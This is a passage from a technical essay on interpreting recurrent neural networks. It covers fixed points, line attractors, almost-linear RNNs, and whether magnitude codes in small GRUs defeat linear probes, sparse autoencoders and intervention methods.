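With no input, the state $h$ becomes $\tanh(2h)$. A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged, and this unit has three, at 0 and about ±0.958. If the state starts at 0.1, it moves to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, then settles at 0.958. If it starts at −0.1, it follows the mirror image of this path to −0.958.

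The slope of the update at a fixed point determines what happens to a small displacement. Here that slope is $2(1 - h^2)$. At 0 it is 2, so a small displacement doubles at every step and the state moves away from 0. At ±0.958 it is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to about a sixth at every step. The unit therefore stores one bit, the sign of $h$, and corrects small errors in it. A linear unit with the update $h \to ah$ can't do this, because it multiplies both the stored value and the errors by $a$. Both shrink if $a$ is between 0 and 1, grow if $a$ is above 1, and stay the same if $a$ is exactly 1.

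The effect of an input depends on the current state. A pulse of −1 moves the state from 0.958 to 0.72, and the state then returns to 0.958. From the same starting point, a pulse of −3 moves the state to −0.80, and it then settles at −0.958, which flips the bit. Two pulses of −1.5 flip the bit if they are consecutive, but not if the state has a few steps to recover between them. The pulses therefore don't make fixed contributions to a running total, unlike the inputs in the unrolled linear recurrence.

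A linear probe can recover the bit from a single snapshot of $h$ by checking whether $h$ is positive, even though the mechanism that holds the bit is nonlinear.

### Fixed-point analysis

With hundreds of units, nobody can find the fixed points by plotting the update. The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. They worked with networks in continuous time, where $\dot{x} = F(x)$ and $F(x)$ is the velocity of the state. In a network that moves in steps, the corresponding quantity is the difference between the next state and the present one. The analysis has four steps:

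1. Run the trained network on its task and collect a sample of the states it passes through.
2. Starting from each of these, adjust the state, leaving the weights alone, to minimise $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(x) \rVert^2$, half the squared speed.
3. Keep the states where $q$ ends up very small. If it is zero to within numerical precision, the state is a fixed point, and otherwise it is a slow point.
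4. At each of these points, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the update rule, and find its eigenvalues.

Running the network would find only the stable fixed points, and running it backwards would find only those that are unstable in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others. Minimising $q$ can find all three kinds, because $q$ does not depend on the direction in which the state would move. In the one-unit network, minimising $q$ in small steps from 0.1 leads to the unstable point at 0, although the network would move from 0.1 to 0.958.

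The eigenvalues play the part of the slope in the one-unit example. Each belongs to a mode, a pattern of activity that evolves independently of the others near the point. In a network that moves in steps, a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has been multiplied by $\lambda^k$ after $k$ steps. It decays if $|\lambda|$ is below 1, grows if $|\lambda|$ is above 1, and rotates if $\lambda$ is a complex number. Its time constant

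$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

is the number of steps in which a decaying mode falls to about 37 per cent of its starting size. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, and an eigenvalue of 0.999 gives about 1,000.

Slow points matter because a network that has to hold a value for a limited time doesn't need a perfect resting place. Sussillo and Barak treat linearisation around a point $x^*$ as informative for displacements $\delta$ that satisfy

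$$\lVert F'(x^*)\delta \rVert > \lVert F(x^*) \rVert \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert F'(x^*)\delta \rVert > \lVert \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta F''(x^*)\delta \rVert$$

The first condition requires the linear term to exceed the remaining drift, and the second requires it to exceed the curvature. At a true fixed point the drift is zero, so the first condition is easy to satisfy.

### Memories and the passes between them

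Sussillo and Barak's best-known example is a network of 1,000 units that stores three bits. Pulses of +1 or −1 arrive at random times on three input lines, and each of three outputs has to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own line. Starting from 600 sampled states, the minimisation found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

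The other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between memories that differ in one bit. To test whether the network uses them, the researchers took one transition and varied the size of the pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the state passed closer to the saddle and then crossed to the other memory. The saddle acts like a mountain pass between two valleys and marks how large a pulse must be to change the bit. Only 12 pairs of memories differ in one bit, so training must have produced more than one saddle for some pairs.

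A second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses. Each pulse could take any value in a range, so the network had to store two continuous quantities. The analysis found only two true fixed points, but it also found a two-dimensional surface of slow points, along which the state drifted too slowly to matter in a trial of about 30 seconds. The state returns to this surface from other directions, so the surface is an approximate plane attractor.

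### Line attractors in sentiment classifiers

These tasks are artificial, and Sussillo and Barak said it was not yet clear whether the method would help with more complex ones. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained simple RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and a fourth, gated design on three collections of reviews, and found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture.

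The points lay along a curve, and two or three principal components captured about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. Without input, the state moves onto the curve and then stays almost where it is, so the curve is a line attractor. The state's position along it is a running tally of the sentiment so far. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it.

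Linearising around a fixed point gives a formula for a word's lasting effect. A word with embedding $x$ that the network read $k$ steps ago contributes

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\big(\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x\big)$$

The vector $J^{\text{inp}}x$ is the word's immediate effect on the state. Its dot product with $\ell_a$ is the amount that enters mode $a$, $\lambda_a^k$ is the share that remains after $k$ steps, and $r_a$ is the direction it takes in the state. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens and the next two about 100. Over the length of an average review, about 175 words, the slowest mode keeps about 84 per cent of a word's effect and each of the next two keeps about 17 per cent, so the effect of the first words remains mainly in the slowest mode.

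In that mode, the direction $r_1$ lines up with the curve, which lines up with the readout. These networks could have used a nonlinear code, but training produced something close to a single linear feature. This is good evidence for the linear view on this task, although the task is simple. A classifier that counts words and ignores their order scored 88.5 per cent on the IMDb film reviews, better than all four recurrent designs. On the Yelp reviews, the GRU scored 95.8 per cent and the word-counting classifier scored 93.4.

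Word order matters in phrases such as "not good", where "good" has to push the state the opposite way from usual. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied this with a GRU trained on an artificial language in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The GRU again had a line attractor, and also short-lived modes for the two modifiers. A sum in which "good" always contributes the same vector cannot produce this behaviour.

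The line attractors are also only approximate. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2021), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, catalogued what GRUs with one or two units can do. One unit can be a two-state switch like the tanh unit, and two independent switches give four stable states among nine fixed points. They also found oscillations but could not train a GRU to produce a true continuous attractor. This is compatible with the approximate line attractors, because a network that only has to remember for the length of a review can do so with a chain of slow points.

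Recurrent networks that keep the same kind of running total can have hidden states that form different shapes. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fanthomme and Monasson (2021) trained networks to keep running totals of several signals at once, with older inputs counting for less. They proved that the usual solution for a linear network with one signal keeps the state exactly proportional to the total. With $D$ signals, the states of linear, ReLU and sigmoid networks all stayed near a $D$-dimensional manifold whose shape depended on the activation function. A curve in the hidden states may therefore come from the activation function, and changing that function could straighten the curve without changing the task.

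### How much nonlinearity a task needs

If so much of a trained network's behaviour is linear, its nonlinear units may contribute very little. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) reported that removing the nonlinearity from the recurrence improved accuracy on most tasks in a benchmark of long sequences. Those models still had nonlinear layers between the recurrent ones, so the result applies only to how the models carry information through time.

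Brenner and Koppe (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, turned the amount of nonlinearity into a setting they could vary. Their almost-linear RNN has the update

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W\,\Phi(h_{t-1}) + C x_t + b$$

where $\Phi$ applies a ReLU to $P$ of the units and leaves the others unchanged. The pattern of active and inactive ReLUs selects one of $2^P$ linear updates. With one nonlinear unit the network switches between two linear systems, and with ten it has 1,024 available. The researchers can record which system is active at each step and apply ordinary linear analysis to it. The readout is always linear, so the recurrence has to do the work.

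| Task | No nonlinear units | One nonlinear unit | More nonlinear units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Works | Little change | No significant gain at 100 |
| Copying eight symbols after 200 empty steps | Above chance, but unreliable | Often perfect | Worse, and worst when all are nonlinear |
| Adding two marked numbers in a stream | Impossible | Error lower by orders of magnitude | Modest further gains, then a decline |
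| Applying a rule set by an earlier cue | Chance | Nearly perfect | |
| Eleven cognitive tasks at once | Solves two | Large gains on nearly all | Best number depends on the amount of data |
| Turning commands into action sequences | 20–30% correct | Still unreliable | Over 99.9% with 32 of 128 in both encoder and decoder |

The addition task shows most clearly what a nonlinear unit can contribute. At each step the network receives a number $v$ and a mark $m$, which is 1 for the two numbers it should add and 0 for the rest. A linear network can only add a multiple of $v$ to a multiple of $m$. Giving $v$ a weight of zero would remove the unmarked numbers, but it would remove the marked ones too. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, a single ReLU is enough, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(v + m - 1)$ equals $v$ when the number is marked and 0 when it isn't. The trained networks used a related method.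 Their state followed a slow linear drift and jumped to a different path when a marked number arrived.

On film reviews, the almost-linear networks reproduced the line attractor approximately, as one very slow mode that accounted for 98 per cent of the variance. The copying task, which is closely related to the repeat task, led to a very different mechanism. Brenner and Koppe examined one network with a single nonlinear unit and found that its state moves along a complicated cycle during the delay. The sequence determines where the state enters the cycle, and the state's position when the cue comes determines what the network outputs. The same sequence therefore corresponds to a different hidden state at every step of the delay.

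In the command task, the encoder stores the input and the decoder uses it. An entirely linear encoder reached up to 99 per cent accuracy when the decoder had 64 nonlinear units, but a linear decoder stayed below 80 per cent with any encoder. On this task, then, the network can accumulate its input linearly as long as it decodes the result nonlinearly.

These experiments show what is sufficient in one architecture, not what a GRU does. They also don't separate whether a task needs nonlinearity from whether nonlinear networks are easy to train. On the copying task, the fully nonlinear networks had erratic training losses and large gradients, so their poor scores may reflect difficulty in training. The results also depend on the amount of data. With 20 examples per task, the networks with one to eight nonlinear units did best on the set of eleven tasks, because they reused a few linear systems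 across tasks, but with 500 the fully nonlinear networks did best.

We also can't assume that different networks learn the same mechanism. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found line attractors in all four of their architectures, but *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) reports that RNNs with different activation functions solved the same cognitive tasks with qualitatively different circuits, and generalised differently to unfamiliar inputs. This has some practical importance because nonlinear recurrence may return to large models. *ParaRNN* (2025) removes one of the main reasons for preferring linear RNNs by training nonlinear ones in parallel, and reports results competitive with modern architectures.

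### Representations that change shape

Fixed points describe where the state ends up, but some computations finish before it gets there. The one-unit network is a small example. If two runs without input start at 0.1 and 0.2, the gap between them grows from 0.1 to 0.27 by step two, then shrinks to 0.02 by step five. If they start at −0.1 and 0.1, the gap grows from 0.2 and levels off near 1.9. The update amplifies a difference in sign and, after a few steps, nearly removes a difference in size.

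Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, developed a way to measure this stretching along the path the state actually takes. Suppose that $m$ numbers, $\kappa_1$ to $\kappa_m$, specify an input, such as the strengths of two signals. A small change in $\kappa_i$ moves the state at time $t$ by an amount proportional to the vector $a_i = \partial x / \partial \kappa_i$. The dot products

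$$G_{ij} = a_i \cdot a_j$$

form what geometers call a metric. A large $G_{ii}$ means that the network is spreading out states that differ in $\kappa_i$, and a $G_{ii}$ near zero means that it has nearly merged them. The vectors $a_i$ obey a differential equation of their own, which the researchers solve alongside the network's. They therefore need no fixed points.

They also proved that if the inputs form an $m$-dimensional manifold and the network always starts from the same state, its states lie on a manifold of at most $m + 1$ dimensions. This holds because the input and the time together determine the state. Here $m$ is the number of ways the whole input can vary. A Morse code signal is a single number at any moment, but its possible messages need infinitely many dimensions. The bound is most useful for neuroscience tasks, where $m$ is often 1 or 2. It is of little use for the repeat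 task, whose inputs are discrete symbols that don't vary continuously.

In one experiment, a network received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one mattered, and at time 10 it had to output the sign of that signal. Early in a trial, the metric was about equally large for both signals. By the time the network answered, the component for the irrelevant signal had shrunk substantially, and the network had stretched the relevant signal around zero, where its sign changes. Linear probes trained at these two times could lead to very different conclusions about whether the network represents the irrelevant signal.

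In another experiment, which is closer to storing a sequence, the network received two angles one after the other and, after a variable delay, had to output them in order. Two angles specify a point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the hidden states formed this shape. The torus emerged as the angles arrived and stayed stable during the delay. During recall, the network compressed it along whichever angle it was not about to output, and the direction that encoded the angle being output lined up with the readout.

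Pellegrino and Chadwick measured positive curvature in some places on the torus and negative curvature in others. If each angle had its own subspace, perpendicular to the other's, the surface would have zero curvature everywhere, because the distance between states that differ in one angle could not depend on the other angle. The measurements therefore rule out an exact code of separate perpendicular subspaces in this network, but a researcher can't tell from curvature alone how much accuracy they would lose by assuming one.

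The metric describes how a network warps its inputs, but it doesn't identify the circuit responsible, because networks with different connections can produce the same geometry, as Pellegrino and Chadwick note.

### Where fixed points mislead

Fixed-point analysis can miss important fixed points. The function $q$ can have several minima, so the result depends on where the search starts. When pulses of +3 and −3 drive the one-unit network, its state jumps across zero and always stays at least 0.79 away from it. A gradual minimisation that starts more than 0.44 from zero ends at 0.958 or −0.958, so a search from the states the network visits would find both memories but miss the threshold between them. Starting from many states makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

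Linearisation is also accurate only near the fixed point. At 0.958, the linear approximation predicts that a pulse of −3 will move the state to 0.71, but the state actually moves to −0.80. In the sentiment networks, the approximation around the nearest fixed point was off by only about 10 per cent for a single step, but the errors accumulated over a review, and the linearised LSTM classified far worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so the linearised LSTM's poor accuracy came from the approximation rather than from a limit of linear models.

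Most analyses also set the input to zero or to an average, while a working network receives a new input at every step. A constant input can remove a fixed point. Under a constant input of −1, the one-unit network no longer has a fixed point at 0.958, and a state that starts there turns negative within three steps. Sussillo and Barak studied a network of 200 units that had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. Each frequency had its own fixed point, which existed only under the corresponding input. The state circled far from this point, yet the linear approximation around it still predicted the frequency accurately. A language network receives a different word at each step, so there is no constant input under which to look for fixed points.

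### What a snapshot keeps

Decomposing single hidden states would reveal much of what these networks store. The sentiment tally lies close to one direction, and the network with three memory bits outputs them through a linear readout. For such variables, the dynamical and linear approaches lead to the same conclusion about what the state contains.

Two directions can look alike in a collection of activations even though one fades within a few words and the other persists for a thousand. The activations also contain few examples of states near the saddle points, because the network passes near them only briefly, so a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's usual states would have little to learn from. The weights contain the missing information, and anyone studying the network can inspect them.

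The copying network shows how knowing the weights can help. Even if a linear probe could read the stored sequence at step 50 of the delay, the same probe would probably fail at step 60, because the state has changed. The network stays in one linear region between those steps, so the later state is a fixed linear function of the earlier one, plus a constant. If that function is invertible, someone who knows the update rule can convert the step 50 probe into one that works at step 60 without retraining.

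But knowing how a state moves doesn't always reveal what it contains. Jordan and colleagues point out that a GRU's update gate changes how fast the state moves without changing where its fixed points are. When the gate is almost closed, every state is a slow point. The small GRUs in the repeat task, whose gates close as tokens arrive, could hold a sequence without having an attractor for it. A search for slow points in such a network might show little more than the closed gates, and we would still have to analyze the state itself to find the order of the tokens.

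## Is a magnitude code really nonlinear?

Csordás and colleagues classify the magnitude code as falling outside the linear representation hypothesis. But the memory in their toy model is a weighted sum of token vectors, which is what Elhage and colleagues originally described as a linear representation. Whether the code is a counterexample depends on whether the hypothesis requires only that features add up, or also that a linear map can separate them.

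### Addition and scaling

Chris Olah proposed a more careful definition in a July 2024 note published by Anthropic. He calls a representation linear if it has two properties. The first, composition as addition, is that the vectors for different features add together when the features occur together. The second, intensity as scaling, is that stretching or shrinking a feature's vector changes how strongly the feature is present, but not what it means. On a weekday circle, for example, the angle would represent the day, and the distance from the centre would represent only the strength.

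The toy code has the first property. Its memory of the sequence b, a, b is b + 0.4a + 0.16b, with one term per token. It lacks the second if the features are pairings of a token and a position, such as "b in first place". Multiplying the vector for "b in first place" by 0.4 gives the vector for "b in second place", so a change in length changes the meaning, whereas Olah requires a change in direction.

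He also wrote that if representations were not linear in this sense, researchers would have to rethink basic questions such as how to interpret a network's weights. The toy code shows why. When features have separate directions, the dot product of a neuron's incoming weights with a feature's direction gives the feature's effect on that neuron. But in the toy code, a neuron whose weights give a response of 1 to b in third place must give a response of 1/0.16 = 6.25 to b in first place, so no choice of weights makes it respond to the third place alone.

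A defender of the linear view can reply that the features are the tokens, and that a token's intensity is its priority in the queue for output. The code then has one direction per token, a longer vector means a higher priority, and both of Olah's properties hold. This reply has some merit, because at every output step the toy model reads the coefficients with a linear map and writes the token with the largest coefficient. But the priorities alone don't give the full sequence, because to learn that a coefficient of 1.16 means first and third place, a researcher also needs to know the scales and how to split the coefficient into a sum of them.

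In the discussion under *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith warns against defending the hypothesis this way. By a feature he means a direction with a specific function in the model, so a mechanism that is hard to describe with such directions counts as evidence against the strong hypothesis. He adds that people often save the hypothesis by making the definition vaguer.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If vectors that differ only in length count as one feature at different strengths, "b in first place" and "b in third place" are the same feature. If length matters, they are two features that share a direction. Lee and colleagues list the GRU code as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis and take the feature to be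 token position. With that choice the code is not linear, because the toy memory contains only token vectors of different lengths and no vector for a position.

### Eight sequences on a line

When a memory stores three tokens, each either a or b, with scales 1, 0.4 and 0.16, the coefficients of a and b always add up to 1.56. The coefficient of a therefore determines the whole memory, so the eight possible memories lie on a line. Any linear readout can only rise or fall steadily along that line.

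| Sequence | Coefficient of a | a in position 1? | a in position 2? | a in position 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b b b | 0 | no | no | no |
| b b a | 0.16 | no | no | yes |
| b a b | 0.4 | no | yes | no |
| b a a | 0.56 | no | yes | yes |
| a b b | 1 | yes | no | no |
| a b a | 1.16 | yes | no | yes |
| a a b | 1.4 | yes | yes | no |
| a a a | 1.56 | yes | yes | yes |

A linear classifier on these memories amounts to one threshold on the coefficient of a. Any threshold between 0.56 and 1 classifies position 1 perfectly. The answer for position 2 changes three times down the table, so no single threshold can classify all eight sequences correctly, and the best one gets six right. The answer for position 3 changes from each row to the next, and the best threshold gets five right.

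The limit is tighter for whole sequences. With three positions, a linear probe has three thresholds, which cut the line into four intervals. The probe gives the same answer everywhere within an interval, so it can decode at most four of the eight sequences. With nine positions it can decode at most 10 of 512, or about 2 per cent. Csordás and colleagues found that linear probes decoded 1 per cent of the sequences from their 64-unit GRUs. Their task had 30 tokens and sequences of varying length, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the toy model predicts a very low score.

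A nonlinear function can read every position, because all eight coefficients are different, but doing so in one pass takes a complicated function. With nine positions, the answer for the last position changes 511 times along the line. An MLP with one hidden layer of $n$ ReLUs computes a function with at most $n + 1$ straight pieces, each of which can cross a threshold once, so it would need at least 510 hidden units. Removing the tokens one at a time takes only nine comparisons. In the three-token case, the decoder compares the coefficient of a with 0.78 and subtracts 1 if it is larger, then compares the remainder with 0.28 and subtracts 0.4 if it is larger, then compares what is left with 0.08. The difficulty of decoding in one pass may partly explain why the MLP probe did almost as badly as the linear one on the small GRUs.

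### Linear encoding without linear decoding

Let $e_{v,j}$ be 1 if token $v$ is in position $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_v$ be the vector for token $v$. The toy memory is

$$h = \sum_{v}\sum_{j} e_{v,j}\,\gamma^{\,j-1} x_v$$

This is a linear function of the indicators $e_{v,j}$. The eight cases show that no linear function of $h$ recovers them all, so only the decoding is nonlinear.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make this distinction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, splitting the linear representation hypothesis into linear representation and linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is $Az$, where $z$ lists the features' values and each column of the matrix $A$ is one feature's vector. Linear accessibility means that for every feature $i$ there is a probe vector $w_i$ whose dot product with the activation is within some small error of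 $z_i$. Researchers have often treated the two as equivalent. For example, Elhage and colleagues wrote that a neuron in the next layer can pick out any feature the network represents linearly. The toy code has linear representation, but a neuron can't pick out b in third place.

Garg and colleagues also put bounds on the extra width that linear decoding needs. With $m$ possible features, of which at most $k$ are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$ is enough for a nonlinear decoder, while a linear decoder needs a number that grows at least as fast as $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$. In the repeat task, $m$ is 270 and $k$ is at most nine, but the formulas leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to determine whether a 64-unit network is wide enough for a linear code.

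### What a sparse autoencoder would find

Garg and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on linear representation in its decoder and linear accessibility in its encoder. The toy code has only the first property, so we can work out what an ideal SAE would do with it. We derive this from the toy model, not from an experiment on a trained network.

An SAE with two atoms, one pointing along a and the other along b, can exactly reconstruct the memories of all eight three-token sequences of a and b. For the sequence b, a, b, the coefficients are 1.16 for b and 0.4 for a. Any other pair of atoms that reconstructed every memory would have to point further apart, which would make the coefficients larger and raise the sparsity penalty. When the penalty is small, training should therefore favor one atom per token.

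This SAE would pass the usual checks. Its reconstruction error is zero, so replacing the memory with the reconstruction would not change the output. Each atom also has an obvious meaning, because it is active exactly when its token occurs. But the same two atoms are active for all six sequences that contain both tokens, so which atoms are active does not determine the order of the tokens. The coefficients encode the order, but researchers normally read them as intensities. Someone who saw 1.16 for b and 0.4 for a would probably conclude that b was more prominent in the sequence, not that b came first and third.

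A larger dictionary would not separate the positions. Atoms have length 1, so separate atoms for b in first, second and third place would be three copies of the same vector. The encoder also couldn't assign them the right coefficients, because each coefficient is a ReLU applied to a linear function. Along the line of memories, a coefficient can rise or fall but not do both, while the answer for position 2 switches three times. Similarly, a theorem by Garg and colleagues implies that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features a network can store.

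An SAE could identify the order if it had one atom for each whole sequence and an encoder that could pick the right one. The sparsity penalty would favor this, because a single atom pointing at the memory of b, a, b needs a coefficient of only 1.23, while the two token atoms need a total of 1.56. But 30 tokens can form about 20 trillion sequences of nine, so the SAE would need that many atoms. It would also be a lookup table of the kind Smith warned about.

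A low reconstruction error can also hide the loss of entire tokens. If the token vectors are perpendicular and the tokens are random, each position contributes 0.16 times as much variance as the one before it. In a sequence of nine, positions four to nine together contribute about 0.4 per cent, so an SAE could explain 99.6 per cent of the variance and lose the last six tokens completely.

A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the structure of a code. The error can be zero when that structure is hidden in the SAE's coefficients, and very small when most of the tokens are missing. Unlike in the toy model, the token vectors in a trained GRU need not be perpendicular and the gates respond to context, so a real SAE would make some errors. Those errors would not necessarily reveal that the order is missing. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024)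 raises the more general question of how the way networks combine features might affect the search for interpretable ones.

### Additive fits succeed on both kinds of code

The same reasoning applies to the tensor product fits of Zhang and McCoy. The toy code is a tensor product with one-dimensional position vectors, whose values are 1, 0.4 and 0.16. A fit with 64-dimensional position vectors can also reproduce it, because the learned linear map that follows can project those vectors onto a line.

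Their analogy test, which adds and subtracts whole states, would also succeed on a magnitude code. In the toy code, replacing the second token changes the state by 0.4 times the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, whatever the other tokens are, so the analogies hold exactly.

Only the unbinding step fails, because position vectors with a single entry are never linearly independent. A magnitude code would therefore produce good additive fits but weak linear probes, the pattern Zhang and McCoy found at some positions in their GRUs and LSTMs.

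Their fits therefore don't refute the magnitude code. They don't claim a refutation, and they say that tensor products can capture structures like the one Csordás and colleagues describe. The fits also don't show that their networks use a magnitude code. One way to find out would be to check whether the fitted vectors for the same token in different positions differ in direction or only in length. Momeni and colleagues made a similar comparison for phonemes in their LSTM and found that both direction and length changed.

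### When coordinates shrink at different rates

The eight-case proof assumes every coordinate of the state shrinks at the same rate. In a trained GRU the rates can differ, and a linear probe may then separate a token's vectors in different positions.

Suppose the vector for b is (1, 1), and that the first coordinate shrinks by a factor of 0.4 per position and the second by 0.2. The vectors for b in the first three positions are then (1, 1), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.16, 0.04). The probe vector (5, −5) gives 0 for the first position and 1 for the second, which no linear probe could do if the vectors differed only in magnitude. But it also gives 0.6 for the third position, and no probe can give 1 for the second position and 0 for both others, because three vectors in a plane can't be independent. A third coordinate with its own rate would make them independent. For a single token, it is always enough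 to have as many different rates as positions.

Garg and colleagues prove that a network can store all its features along almost the same direction and still make each one linearly accessible, because each probe vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' vectors. But linear access is impossible if the features' vectors are exactly parallel.

Near-parallel feature vectors make readings sensitive to noise. The probe vector (5, −5) is about seven times as long as a unit vector, so random noise of 0.1 in each coordinate becomes noise of about 0.7 in a reading that should be 0 or 1. Garg and colleagues show that, in general, if the feature vectors and probe vectors all have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate, then the vectors for different features must be nearly perpendicular.

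A pure magnitude code and a code with separate directions are therefore the two ends of a range, and networks can fall anywhere between them. The linear probes of Csordás and colleagues roughly indicate where their GRUs fall. The probes decoded 1 per cent of sequences at 48 and 64 units, 31 per cent at 128, 89 per cent at 256, 97 per cent at 512 and 99 per cent at 1,024. The scale edit works at all of these sizes, so the same additive formula describes both states that a linear probe can hardly decode and states that it decodes almost perfectly.

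The reply that real GRUs scale each coordinate differently is therefore fairly strong for the larger networks but weak for those with 48 and 64 units. The coordinates in these smaller networks may well shrink at somewhat different rates, but evidently not in a way that lets a linear probe decode whole sequences.

### Which version of the hypothesis fails

The small GRUs correctly repeat nearly all their sequences, but a linear probe can read hardly any of them. This is good evidence against the claim that a linear map can read everything a network uses. It is also evidence against the claim that every feature has its own direction or subspace, if "token $v$ in position $j$" counts as a feature. Csordás and colleagues have the second claim in mind. They describe a linear representation as one in which each position has its own subspace and is accessible independently of the others.

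The claim that activations are sums of feature vectors is consistent with these results. Activations in the toy magnitude code are such sums, and the success of the scale edit suggests that those in the small GRUs nearly are. To refute this version of the claim, researchers would need a network in which one item's contribution depends on the other items in a way that affects the output.

The GRU that learned to reverse the sentiment of words after "not" is a better candidate for a nonlinear representation than the magnitude code. Its final prediction is a linear readout of the state, so its nonlinearity is in the encoding, while the magnitude code's is in the decoding. But here too, a defender of the linear view can choose different features, such as the sentiment of the text so far, and the state looks linear again.

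The magnitude code does not refute the weak form of the hypothesis, since the larger GRUs learned linearly readable codes on the same task. Smith has since written that he should have been more confident about the strong form and called it wrong in his title. His main reason was a regress argument, not evidence from recurrent networks, and it applies to versions of the hypothesis in which every direction has a single meaning. The argument is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still need to explain how the feature understands the concept.

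## Can probes and interventions tell a linear code from a nonlinear one?

The evidence for a magnitude code in small GRUs is that linear methods fail on these networks and a method designed around scale succeeds. Either result could reflect the method more than the network. A linear search may be too weak to find subspaces that exist, and a flexible method may succeed because it computes the answer itself.

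Researchers have long worried about probes because a powerful enough one can work out a property from any activation that still contains the input, whether or not the network ever does so. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that nonlinear interventions have the same weakness. Interventions had seemed safer because they test whether the network's own output changes as predicted.

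### An alignment map that fits any algorithm

To test whether a network implements some algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map. This is an invertible function $\phi$ that translates an activation into new coordinates, some of which the researcher reserves for each of the algorithm's variables. To swap a variable, the researcher translates the activations for both inputs, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and translates the result back:

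$$\hat h = \phi^{-1}\big( m \odot \phi(h^{\text{source}}) + (1 - m) \odot \phi(h^{\text{base}}) \big)$$

This formula replaces the rotation in the formula for the subspace swaps with $\phi$. As before, $m$ is 1 for the swapped coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

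Without that restriction, Sutter and colleagues prove, some alignment map makes every swap succeed for any network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one, as with strings of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
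3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes the network produce it without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order of computation, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These are mild conditions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the condition on distinct activations with probability 1, ignoring rounding. The condition on outputs can fail if the vocabulary is very large compared with the activation, but this seems rare in practice.

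To see how the proof works, suppose a network repeats two-token sequences of a and b, and the hypothesis is that it stores each position separately. Number the hidden states for aa, ab, ba and bb from 1 to 4, and let $\phi$ send state $n$ to the pair $(n, n)$, so that either coordinate alone identifies the whole input. Taking the first coordinate from ab and the second from ba gives (2, 3). No input produces this pair, so the researcher is free to choose which activation it maps back to. The hypothesis predicts the output aa, so they choose one that makes the network write aa. Doing the same for all 12 mixed pairs makes every swap succeed.

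A different algorithm stores the first token and whether the two tokens are the same. Under this algorithm, (2, 3) means that the first token is a and the tokens differ, so the researcher translates it back to an activation that makes the network write ab. Every swap succeeds again, so both algorithms fit the network perfectly even though they give different accounts of what it stores.

Since $\phi$ has to be invertible, each mixed pair needs its own activation. There are only countably many possible swaps, and there are always enough activations for them. This is because a network's outputs change continuously with its activations, so an activation that clearly produces aa has uncountably many neighbours that also produce it.

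The alignment map in this proof is a lookup table. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output, and the map supplies everything else the proof needs. A rotation has much less freedom, because the edited activation is always part of one real activation plus part of another.

### Aligning models that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. The simplest used the neurons as they are, the next allowed any rotation or reflection, and the most complex were reversible residual networks, which are nonlinear but easy to invert.

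In one task, a network receives four vectors and decides whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?". A three-layer MLP with 16 units per layer learned this almost perfectly. The researchers tested an algorithm that works out each equality separately and then compares the two answers. With linear maps, accuracy dropped substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two intermediate answers are easiest to find earlier in the network. But accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers when the maps were nonlinear. The most complex map still reached over 80 per cent on an MLP with random weights, where guessing gives 50.

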